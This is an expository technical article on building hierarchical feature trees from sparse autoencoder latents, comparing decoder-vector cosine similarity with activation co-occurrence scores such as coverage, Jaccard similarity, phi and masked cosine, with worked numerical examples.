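# Decoder similarity and activation co-occurrence as ways to build feature trees from sparse autoencoders

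## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of a feature tree

A feature tree arranges the concepts that researchers find inside a neural network from general to specific, with a broad concept such as mathematics at the top and narrower ones such as algebra and geometry below it. Researchers find these concepts using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a language model's internal state into thousands of units, or latents. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences, or the word "the" in mathematical prose. A sparse autoencoder usually produces these latents as a flat list, so building a tree requires a measure of which latents belong together. The two main measures are decoder similarity, which compares the latents' decoder weights, and activation co-occurrence, which measures how often latents are active on the same text. They can produce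 different trees.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it represents each token by a vector of numbers, the activation. A single entry of this vector rarely has a clear meaning by itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space, one for each concept.

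A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of numbers $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, most of them zero, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write the two steps in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

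$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ belongs to one latent. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$; its dot product with the activation, plus a bias, gives the latent's score. In the simplest case, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A latent fires when its entry is above zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the second equation is a weighted sum of these vectors plus a bias, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$. So every latent has an encoder vector that determines when it fires and a decoder vector that it adds to the reconstruction. These are separate parameters, so they can come to point in different directions during training.

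This small example of the arithmetic uses concepts from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) and invented numbers. The autoencoder has three latents, and its input activations have two entries. Latent 1 stands for "starts with S" and has the decoder vector (1, 0), latent 2 stands for the word "short" and has (0, 1), and latent 3 stands for digits and has (0.6, −0.8). The encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors, the encoder biases are −0.1, −0.1 and −0.5, and there is no decoder bias. Suppose the token "short" produces the activation (2, 1). The scores are 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 for latent 1, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for latent 2, and 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1 for latent 3, which the ReLU sets to zero. The decoder returns 1.9 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (1.9, 0.9), so the squared error is 0.02.

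Training has to keep this error small and the list sparse at the same time. The older recipe minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

where the second term, the L1 penalty, charges for every bit of latent activity and $\lambda$ sets the price. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule they call TopK: for each token the encoder keeps the *k* largest entries and zeroes the rest. With *k* = 1 the example above would lose latent 2, the reconstruction would be (1.9, 0), and the squared error would jump to 1.01. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) loosens the rule by keeping the *n* × *k* largest entries across a batch of *n* tokens, which lets one token use more latents than another.

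The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on one token. TopK sets L0 directly, whereas the L1 method requires tuning $\lambda$ to reach a given L0. L0 is much smaller than the autoencoder's dictionary, which is its full set of latents. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents with a target L0 of 50, so about 0.3% of the latents in the largest dictionary fire on a typical token.

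L0 also affects when a latent fires. Chanin and colleagues found that latents that track the first letter of a word tend to fire wrongly less often but miss more cases when the dictionary's L0 is low, and the reverse when it is high. Under TopK, a latent with a positive score still doesn't fire if *k* others score higher, an effect that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. How often two latents fire together therefore depends partly on the sparsity setting, and a co-occurrence count means little unless that setting is known.

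### Feature splitting

The idea that latents might form a hierarchy came from comparing dictionaries of different sizes. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained a series of sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model and looked for latents that respond to base64, which encodes binary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents had one, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. The researchers called this feature splitting.

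The three middle-sized latents differed in ways the researchers had not been looking for. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The digit latent made much the same next tokens likely as the letter latent, but it raised the probability of digits far less, probably because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into a single token. The researchers could not tell what the third latent responded to until they noticed that it fired strongly on the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. It fired on base64 strings that decode to readable ASCII text.

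Splitting is not direct evidence of a hierarchy in the model itself, though Luo and colleagues treat it as such. When Bricken and colleagues traced a group of latents for technical writing through their dictionaries, the larger dictionaries did have more specific latents. For example, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose had a counterpart for "the" in machine-learning text, which made continuations such as "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. But latents merged as well as split between one dictionary size and the next, so the graph they drew was, in their words, "more complex than a tree".

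Leask and colleagues later explained how merging can arise. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. A small dictionary can cover them with six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one fires. Sparsity training favours the second arrangement even though the model has no special concept of a blue square. In dictionaries trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the researchers found some latents whose decoder vectors were close to those of several latents in a smaller dictionary, and others with no close counterpart there. A narrow latent in a large dictionary may therefore have one natural parent, several, or none, and some of the narrowness may come from the training objective rather than from how the language model organises its concepts.

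### What people want from a tree

The most obvious reason to build a feature tree is that a dictionary can be too large to read as a list. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead, meaning that they had stopped firing. A tree would let a researcher start from a few broad latents and descend only where something looks interesting, much as Bricken and colleagues did by hand with base64. In one branch from Luo and colleagues, a latent for science, technology and research leads to one for scientific disciplines, which leads in turn to a latent for the words "science" and "scientists" and another for names of disciplines such as biology and physics. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, describe another use in steering, which means changing a model's output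 by turning latents up or down. Without a hierarchy, someone who wants to change everything to do with tennis has to find and adjust many separate latents.

Feature trees are also of theoretical interest because they could help test whether models organise concepts in hierarchies, as people do. The examples so far suggest a partial resemblance. In autoencoders that Grandien and colleagues trained on CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions, a latent for birds had various kinds of bird below it, along with angels. A latent for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, a grouping that depends on the English word.

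*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It examines links in which one latent's firing contexts contain another's, and counts a link as taxonomic only if the two latents share at least half of their top eight entries. Of 916 links in the central part of its graph, 99.6% failed, as did 95.2% of 3,409 others. In the failed links, one latent helped to predict where the other would fire but was not a broader version of it. The test is strict, since a broad latent's top eight entries might include none of a given child's. Still, the paper's worked example also supports the sceptical view, since only a few descendants of a latent for sentence openers such as "Although" and "However" were real specialisations.

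### Parents, children and the choices behind a tree

In a feature tree, each link runs from a more general latent, the parent, to a more specific one, the child. Children of the same parent are siblings. Each latent has at most one parent, and if many have none, the result is a forest of separate trees. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, join these trees by adding an imaginary root as the parent of every latent without one. Grandien and colleagues drop the single-parent rule and allow any directed graph without cycles, on the grounds that a concept can fall under more than one heading, as a blue square falls under both "blue" and "square".

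There is less agreement on what makes one latent "more general" than another. Chanin and colleagues require the parent to fire every time the child does, while Grandien and colleagues require only that the child's presence typically implies the parent's. Trained latents often violate the stricter definition, notably through absorption, in which a general latent does not fire because a specific one already carries its meaning.

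Studies differ in whether they take parent and child latents from the same dictionary. Bricken et al., Leask et al. and Luo et al. compare dictionaries of increasing size, with the parent in the smaller dictionary and the child in the larger. Chanin et al. and Cao et al. look for both in one dictionary. A tree built within one dictionary can include a general latent only if that latent remains alongside its specialisations. In the base64 example, the dictionary of 4,096 latents contains three siblings but no parent, because the broad latent exists only in the dictionary of 512. Chanin et al. found similar siblings within a single dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for the upper-case letter. A tree built across dictionaries takes its general latents from a separate, coarser dictionary, but a concept that does not split will appear in both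 dictionaries, and the link between the two copies will not represent a specialisation.

In either setting, a method for building trees must specify which pairs of features to link, which feature in each pair is the parent, and where to stop linking.

A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million possible pairs, so choosing among them requires a score that a computer can calculate for every pair. Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between two latents' decoder vectors, which is high when both latents change the reconstruction in nearly the same direction. Co-occurrence is any statistic of how often two latents fire on the same token or in the same stretch of text. The two measures can disagree, as they do in the invented example above. Latents 1 and 2 fire together on "short" although their decoder vectors are at right angles, which gives a similarity of zero. Latents 1 and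 3 have a similarity of 0.6 but do not fire together on that token.

When a link joins latents from two dictionaries of different sizes, the latent from the smaller dictionary is the parent. Within one dictionary, the method needs an asymmetric measure to decide which latent is the parent. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot identify the parent. Grandien and colleagues instead use conditional firing probabilities, which can be high in one direction and low in the other.

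Both methods leave some latents out of the tree. Luo and colleagues match each latent with its most similar candidate parent in the next smaller dictionary, then leave the 20% with the weakest matches unattached. Grandien and colleagues keep every pair above a threshold, then discard very small groups and overly connected latents. On CLIP, the resulting graph included only about a third of the latents in an ordinary TopK dictionary, or roughly 2,100, and about 80 of those were deeper than the second level.

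## Linking latents by the similarity of their decoder vectors

The formula for the decoder similarity of two latents $i$ and $j$ is

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two decoder vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Training normally keeps every decoder vector at length 1, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, so the cosine is the dot product. Multiplying the decoder matrix by its own transpose gives the similarity of every pair in a dictionary, without running the language model on any text. Bussmann and Leask chose this measure to compare dictionaries in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* partly because it takes so little compute, after finding that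 for similar latents it correlates closely with a measure based on firing.

### Why the decoder vector

Comparing decoder vectors shows how similar the latents' contributions to the reconstruction are. Encoder vectors are a less direct guide, because training shapes them both to detect the right concept and to keep the latent from activating on neighbouring ones. Bussmann and Leask credit this argument to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

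An invented example in two dimensions shows how a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can differ. Suppose two latents have decoder vectors that match the directions of their concepts, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is 0.6. When only the second concept is present, the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and an encoder vector of (1, 0) would give the first latent a score of 0.6 even though its concept is absent. An encoder vector of (1, −0.75) avoids this because it scores 1 on the first concept alone and 0 on the second. The corresponding encoder vector for the second latent is (0, 1.25). The cosine between these two encoder vectors is −0.6, so comparing encoders would make the latents look opposed even though their decoder vectors point in similar directions.

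Trained autoencoders show the same separation, but it is milder. In one trained on a one-layer language model, the median cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was about 0.5, excluding latents that almost never fire. For a parent and child in one dictionary, Cao and colleagues derive that the child's encoder vector settles near $\mathbf{d}_c - k\,\mathbf{d}_p$, the child's decoder vector minus a multiple of the parent's. The dot product of the child's encoder vector with the parent's decoder vector is then roughly zero, so this dot product can't distinguish correct parent-child pairs from incorrect ones.

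Encoder vectors are more useful for finding the same latent in two separately trained dictionaries than for linking a parent latent to its child. Paulo and Belrose matched latents across dictionaries once by encoder and once by decoder, and found that the two sets of cosine similarities were strongly correlated. A plausible reason for the difference is that the encoders for two copies of a latent have to distinguish it from similar sets of neighbours, whereas the encoders for a parent and child have to distinguish them from each other.

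### How much similarity arises by chance

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so even a small cosine can be meaningful. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions is (1, 0, …, 0), their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages $1/d$. By symmetry, the cosine has a mean of 0, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, a result that *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also derives. The standard deviation is about 0.036 for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and about 0.021 for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304.

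A method that looks for each latent's nearest neighbour needs a higher baseline, because the largest of many random cosines is much bigger than a typical one. The usual estimate for the largest of $N$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

For a dictionary of 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions, $\ln N$ is 10.11, and the estimate is √(20.22/768) = 0.16. This is slightly high, since the largest cosine has an even chance of exceeding about 0.145. For 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the same formula gives 0.09. But real decoder vectors are not random, and they may share directions that are common in the model's activations, so an unrelated pair can have a cosine above these figures.

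A cosine well above chance is evidence only that two latents write in similar directions. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which latent is the parent. That choice has to be based on dictionary size or, within one dictionary, on something like base rates (how often each latent fires across all tokens). The cosine also doesn't show whether the latents ever fire on the same tokens. For example, latents for Monday and Tuesday could have similar decoder vectors because similar text follows both words, even though no token is both Monday and Tuesday.

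### The geometry of parents and children

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived how the directions for general and specific concepts should relate. They worked with the final layer, which has an "unembedding" vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's probability depends on the dot product of its vector with the final activation. Before comparing directions, they whitened the space, transforming it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

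Their starting point is a requirement on what a concept's vector should do. Adding the vector for "animal" to an activation should make animal words more probable, but it should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird. If it did, the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and one of its subtypes. From this they prove that the parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's:

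$$\mathbf{p}\cdot(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p})=0$$

The child's vector is $\mathbf{c}=\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the parent's vector and $\mathbf{r}$ is a perpendicular vector that distinguishes the child from other members of the parent category.

The cosine now depends on which part the child's decoder vector holds. If it holds only $\mathbf{r}$, its similarity to the parent is zero. If it holds $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r}$, the similarity is

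$$\frac{\|\mathbf{p}\|}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{p}\|^2+\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}}$$

which is 0.71 when $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ have equal length. Siblings that both include the parent's direction resemble each other too. If their distinguishing parts are equally long and perpendicular, the similarity between siblings is the square of the similarity between parent and child:

| Length of **r** relative to **p** | Parent and child, child holds **p** + **r** | Two siblings, both hold **p** + **r** | Parent and child, child holds only **r** |
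|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, a child is always closer to its parent than to a sibling, but no single threshold separates the two relationships. A cut-off of 0.6 would link siblings in the first row and miss the parent-child link in the third. Park and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoder latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would have strongly aligned vectors and might be hard to disentangle, while a dictionary that stored "animal" and then only the differences would separate them cleanly. But decoder similarity would find no hierarchy in such a dictionary.

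*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives an example in which dictionaries of different sizes represent the same three concepts differently. The concepts "pet", "cat" and "dog" have orthogonal directions, and every pet in the data is a cat or a dog. A dictionary with one latent learns the blend (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6. A dictionary with two latents learns (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2. A dictionary with room for all three concepts has a latent for each.

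The step from one latent to two looks like ordinary splitting. Each child has a similarity of 3/√12 ≈ 0.87 to the blend and 0.5 to its sibling. But at the next step, the pure "pet" latent has a similarity of 0.71 to both latents of the middle dictionary. The rule that the parent comes from the smaller dictionary then makes "pet" a child of a latent that fires only on cats, or of one that fires only on dogs. This link is backwards, even though its cosine similarity is what a correct link would produce.

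Evidence for the predicted geometry is mixed. Park and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2B using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated vectors for 593 noun categories and found cosines close to zero between each parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference. Adding the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors also worked as intended, raising the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average while changing the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06.

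*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles would appear even if the categories were meaningless. It repeats the analysis on categories made of unrelated objects, on opposite emotions such as joy and sadness, and on a random, untrained unembedding matrix, and gets much the same result each time. It proposes that this happens because whitening makes token vectors nearly perpendicular. Exactly perpendicular vectors would produce a right angle even for an arbitrary category. Suppose the category contains three tokens with perpendicular unit vectors *a*, *b* and *c*, and its vector is their average, (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3. The dot product of the category vector with *a* is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself, so it is perpendicular to the difference between *a* and the category vector.

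A control by Park and colleagues answers part of this objection. They estimated each category's vector from an independent 70% sample of its words, so the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The right angles remained with the real unembeddings but not with shuffled ones. They also compared whole vectors, which is more relevant to feature trees. After shuffling, parents and children still had similar vectors because their word lists overlap, while siblings became nearly perpendicular. Similarity between siblings is therefore better evidence than similarity between parents and children that the geometry reflects meaning, but it also makes it harder to use the geometry to find parents.

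Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the hierarchical geometry is real but explain it without any special mechanism for hierarchy. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence statistics, produces a similar geometry. In their idealised model, the similarity of two words depends only on the number of steps between them in the tree. "Bird" is therefore as similar to its sibling "fish" as to its grandparent "organism", since each is two steps away through "animal". For their organism words, the fitted curve falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step.

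None of this carries over directly to decoder vectors, because researchers often train sparse autoencoders on middle layers and decoder similarity uses the ordinary dot product without whitening. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that Park and colleagues' method covers only single-token concepts, which excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. The cosines in the table are better read as a guide to what can happen than as thresholds.

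### Clustering the decoder matrix

The simplest use of decoder similarity is to look for groups of latents in one dictionary. The first step converts each cosine into a distance, usually one minus the cosine. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then estimates how densely packed the latents are around each one. As it lowers the density required to form a group, nearby latents join into groups and the groups merge. It keeps the groups that stay intact over a wide range of densities and labels the latents outside them as noise. UMAP, which reduces the number of dimensions while keeping neighbours close together, can compress the vectors before clustering or draw a two-dimensional map of the clusters afterwards. Finally, a person or a language model reads the text on which each cluster's members activate most strongly and looks for a common theme.

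This procedure finds some very clean groups in pretrained dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. One cluster at the first layer contains 17 latents for compass directions, including separate latents for "northern", "southern" and "Western". Another, at layer 5, has eight latents for the days of the week and the word "Yesterday". Projecting those eight onto two dimensions gives the circular arrangement that other researchers had already found for weekdays. The latents in two other groups share a word more than a concept. One group has five latents for different uses of the word "side", and the other covers "points" in the senses of percentages, scores and directions.

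Most latents, however, end up in no cluster. With the best settings, the procedure clustered about 35% of GPT-2 Small's latents, and only at one layer. For Gemma 2 2B, it classified more than 90% as noise at every layer. The share depends heavily on the algorithm's settings, but a few striking clusters are weak evidence of how well the method would organise a whole dictionary.

The clusters are also groups of siblings more than branches of a tree. Neither "northern" nor "southern" is a kind of the other, for example, and the cosines within their cluster don't identify any latent as the parent of the rest. A researcher could treat the whole cluster as a stand-in for the broader latent that a smaller dictionary would have learned, and so move up the hierarchy without training another autoencoder. An observation by Bussmann and Leask gives this some support. Their GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents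 had a single weekday latent, their dictionary of 49,152 had latents for individual days, and the broad latent seemed close to the average of the narrow ones. Such an average is naturally closer to the members than they are to each other. If seven unit vectors all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, their average has a cosine of 0.76 with each.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) clusters decoder vectors by whether they lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, rather than by pairwise closeness, because latents that write into one subspace may jointly encode a single variable. Two vectors in the same plane can be perpendicular or even opposite, so a subspace method can group vectors that a cosine threshold would separate. Like HDBSCAN, it does not make any member of the group the parent.

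### Matching latents between dictionaries

Comparing two dictionaries of different sizes supplies the missing direction. Bussmann and Leask introduced one method for doing this, SAE stitching, which Leask and colleagues developed further. Its original purpose was to find out whether a larger dictionary contains new information or only finer versions of what a smaller one already has, not to build trees.

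The first step is to compare each latent of the larger dictionary with every latent of the smaller one and keep the highest cosine:

$$m_i=\max_j\,\cos\!\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{large}},\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{small}}\right)$$

If $m_i$ is above a threshold, the latent counts as a "reconstruction latent", a copy or refinement of something in the smaller dictionary. Otherwise it counts as "novel". Bussmann and Leask used a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2. In their comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, a latent for the word "with" had a counterpart with a similarity of 0.99, which makes it a near-copy rather than a specialisation. The nearest neighbour of a latent for "make sure" was a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note", with a similarity of only 0.35. That is still far above the value of about 0.13 expected by chance for the best of 768 candidates, so a similarity well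 above chance is not enough to show that one latent is the parent of another.

They then checked the classification by adding the 1,536 latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time and measuring the squared reconstruction error. A latent with new information should reduce the error, while a redundant one should increase it by adding content that the smaller dictionary already reconstructs.

| | Error fell | Error rose |
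|---|---|---|
| Novel ($m_i$ ≤ 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction ($m_i$ > 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

The threshold is much better at identifying new latents than redundant ones. About 96% of the latents classed as novel reduced the error, but so did 32% of those classed as redundant. As expected, where the "make sure" latent fired, the error rose by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one. These results show whether latents carry overlapping information, but not whether one latent is a broader version of another.

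The second step links every pair of latents whose similarity is above the threshold. Bussmann and Leask call the latent from the larger dictionary the child and the one from the smaller dictionary the parent. They then swap each connected group of latents as a unit, removing the parents from the smaller dictionary and inserting their children. L0 almost always falls, because the narrower latents can describe the same content with fewer of them active. A child can be linked to several parents, so building a tree requires keeping only the most similar parent for each child.

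A more serious problem arises when a narrow latent combines several broad ones. If its decoder vector is the sum of $k$ perpendicular parts of equal size, its cosine with each part is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two parts, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. With a threshold of 0.7, a latent made of four such parts would count as novel and have no parent, even if the smaller dictionary contained all four. To investigate such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It used about four components per latent and explained 55% of the variance. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

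The threshold also differs between models. Leask and colleagues chose 0.4 for two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, again because latents below that value tended to reduce the error. The two thresholds are almost the same when divided by the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between random vectors of each model's dimension, at 19.4 for GPT-2 and 19.2 for Gemma, though with only two models this may be a coincidence.

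Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ, so a missing match need not mean that the smaller dictionary lacked room for the concept. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries had a match above 0.7 in another dictionary of equal size. Paulo and Belrose changed only the random starting weights and found that two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Their criterion was stricter because it required the encoder vectors to match as well. They also found more overlap in dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, as the GPT-2 ones were, than in those trained with TopK. Some latents, particularly in TopK dictionaries, may therefore lack a parent only because the smaller dictionary started from different random weights.

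## Linking latents by how often they fire together

Unlike decoder similarity, co-occurrence can only be measured on text. A researcher runs the language model and the autoencoder over a sample and records which latents fire on each token. For any two latents, the record reduces to four counts. In this invented example of 1,000 tokens, the parent is a latent for numbers and the child is a latent for years:

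| | Child fires | Child does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent fires | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Parent does not fire | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The parent fires on every token where the child does, so this is as clean a parent-child pair as the counts can show.

### From four counts to one score

Let $n_{11}$ be the number of tokens on which both latents fire, $n_{10}$ the number on which only the parent fires, $n_{01}$ the number on which only the child fires, and $n_{00}$ the number on which neither fires. Out of $N$ tokens, the parent fires on $n_p=n_{11}+n_{10}$ and the child on $n_c=n_{11}+n_{01}$. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) uses five scores based on these counts. The last row of the table adds activation coverage, which Cao and colleagues identify as the usual criterion for a parent and child.

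| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | $n_{11}/(n_p+n_c-n_{11})$ | 0.20 |
| Dice coefficient | $2n_{11}/(n_p+n_c)$ | 0.33 |
| Overlap coefficient | $n_{11}/\min(n_p,n_c)$ | 1.00 |
| Simple matching coefficient | $(n_{11}+n_{00})/N$ | 0.80 |
| Phi coefficient | $(n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01})/\sqrt{n_p(N-n_p)\,n_c(N-n_c)}$ | 0.40 |
| Activation coverage | $n_{11}/n_c$ | 1.00 |

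The Jaccard similarity *J* of two latents is the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires. The Dice coefficient equals 2*J*/(1 + *J*), so it ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard similarity. Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two latents' firing patterns, with each token marked 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't. It is zero when the latents fire independently.

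Simple matching is poorly suited to sparse autoencoders because it counts tokens on which neither latent fires as agreement. Two latents that each fire on 0.3% of tokens, and never on the same token, score 0.994, well above the 0.80 for the parent and child in the example.

Coverage is the only measure in the table that changes when the two latents swap places. The parent fires on all 50 of the child's tokens, but the child fires on only 50 of the parent's 250, so coverage is 1.0 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. We can use this difference to identify which latent is the parent.

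### Why symmetric scores are low for parents and children

A parent has to fire more often than its child, since it also fires for the child's siblings and for cases that have no latent of their own. Most of the symmetric measures fall as this gap widens. When the child's firings lie entirely within the parent's, Jaccard similarity is simply $n_c/n_p$. If $p$ and $c$ are the base rates of the parent and child, phi is then

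$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-c)}}$$

This is the highest value that phi can take for those base rates. The next table keeps the parent at 250 firings and varies the child, which always fires inside the parent:

| Child's firings | Coverage | Jaccard | Dice | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Two latents that each fire on 50 tokens and share 25 of them have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 and a phi of 0.47. Both scores are higher than those of the perfectly nested pair in the middle row, even though neither latent contains the other. A graph built from either score would link these partial duplicates before it linked years to numbers, and it would be most likely to miss the most specialised children.

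The overlap coefficient is also symmetric, but it avoids this problem. It divides by the smaller of the two totals, which gives the larger of the two coverages. This is always the more frequent latent's coverage of the rarer one, so the overlap coefficient and both base rates are enough to recover coverage and its direction.

### Masked cosine similarity

All these scores treat a faint activation the same as a strong one. Masked cosine similarity, which Bricken and colleagues introduced to trace feature splitting, takes activation strength into account. The score is the larger of two cosines between the latents' activations, one computed over the tokens where the first latent fires and the other over the tokens where the second fires. Bricken and colleagues originally linked latents that scored above about 0.4.

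Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the measure a direction by using only the tokens on which the prospective child fires. If $T_c$ is the set of those tokens, the cosine is

$$\frac{\sum_{x\in T_c} f_p(x)\,f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x\in T_c} f_p(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x\in T_c} f_c(x)^2}}$$

Suppose the child fires on four tokens with strengths 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the parent fires with strength 4 on the first two tokens only, the masked cosine is 0.89. If it fires with strength 4 on the last two only, the masked cosine is 0.45. Coverage is 0.5 in both cases, but the masked cosine is higher when the parent fires where the child is strongest. However, the cosine does not depend on the overall scale of either latent's activations, so a parent that fires on all four tokens at a strength of only 0.1 scores 0.95.

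To reduce the influence of barely active latents, Bussmann and colleagues multiplied the cosine by the child's maximum activation divided by the parent's, and set the cut-off at 0.6. A child whose maximum is less than 60% of its parent's can therefore never reach the cut-off, however closely their activations match. The scaling also raises the score when the parent is the weaker latent. If the maximums in the last example are 2 for the child and 0.1 for the parent, the ratio is 20 and the scaled score is about 19.

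Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the directed measure, with or without the scaling, and using either real activation strengths or 1 for every positive value. The unscaled version with ones found the most pairs that passed their test, which requires both latents' decoder vectors to match a separately estimated direction for the child's concept. The scaled version with real strengths did worst at every sparsity level. With ones, the cosine is $\sqrt{q}$ when the parent fires on a share $q$ of the child's tokens. The best version therefore ranks pairs in the same order as coverage, and a cut-off of 0.6 corresponds to a coverage of 0.36.

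The comparison may favour coverage, though, because the researchers ran it on their own Tree SAE. This architecture sets a child's activation to zero whenever its assigned parent is inactive, so the assigned pairs have perfect coverage. Activation strengths might be more useful in an ordinary SAE.

Bussmann and colleagues used their measure to draw trees across six dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 latents, for a small model trained on children's stories. Starting from a latent in one dictionary, they found every latent in the next larger one whose score with it exceeded the cut-off, then repeated the search from each of those. When a latent had several possible parents, they kept the one with the highest score. They describe the trees as targeted views of related latents and warn against treating them as a full map of the model.

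### What counts as firing together

Co-occurrence also depends on how much text counts as "together". Latents for opening and closing quotation marks never fire on the same token, so their coverage is 0 when measured per token but close to 1 when measured per paragraph. Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens because they were looking for latents that fire in the same kind of document. In blocks of that size, latents for Monday and Tuesday can co-occur, as can latents for mathematical symbols and the word "theorem".

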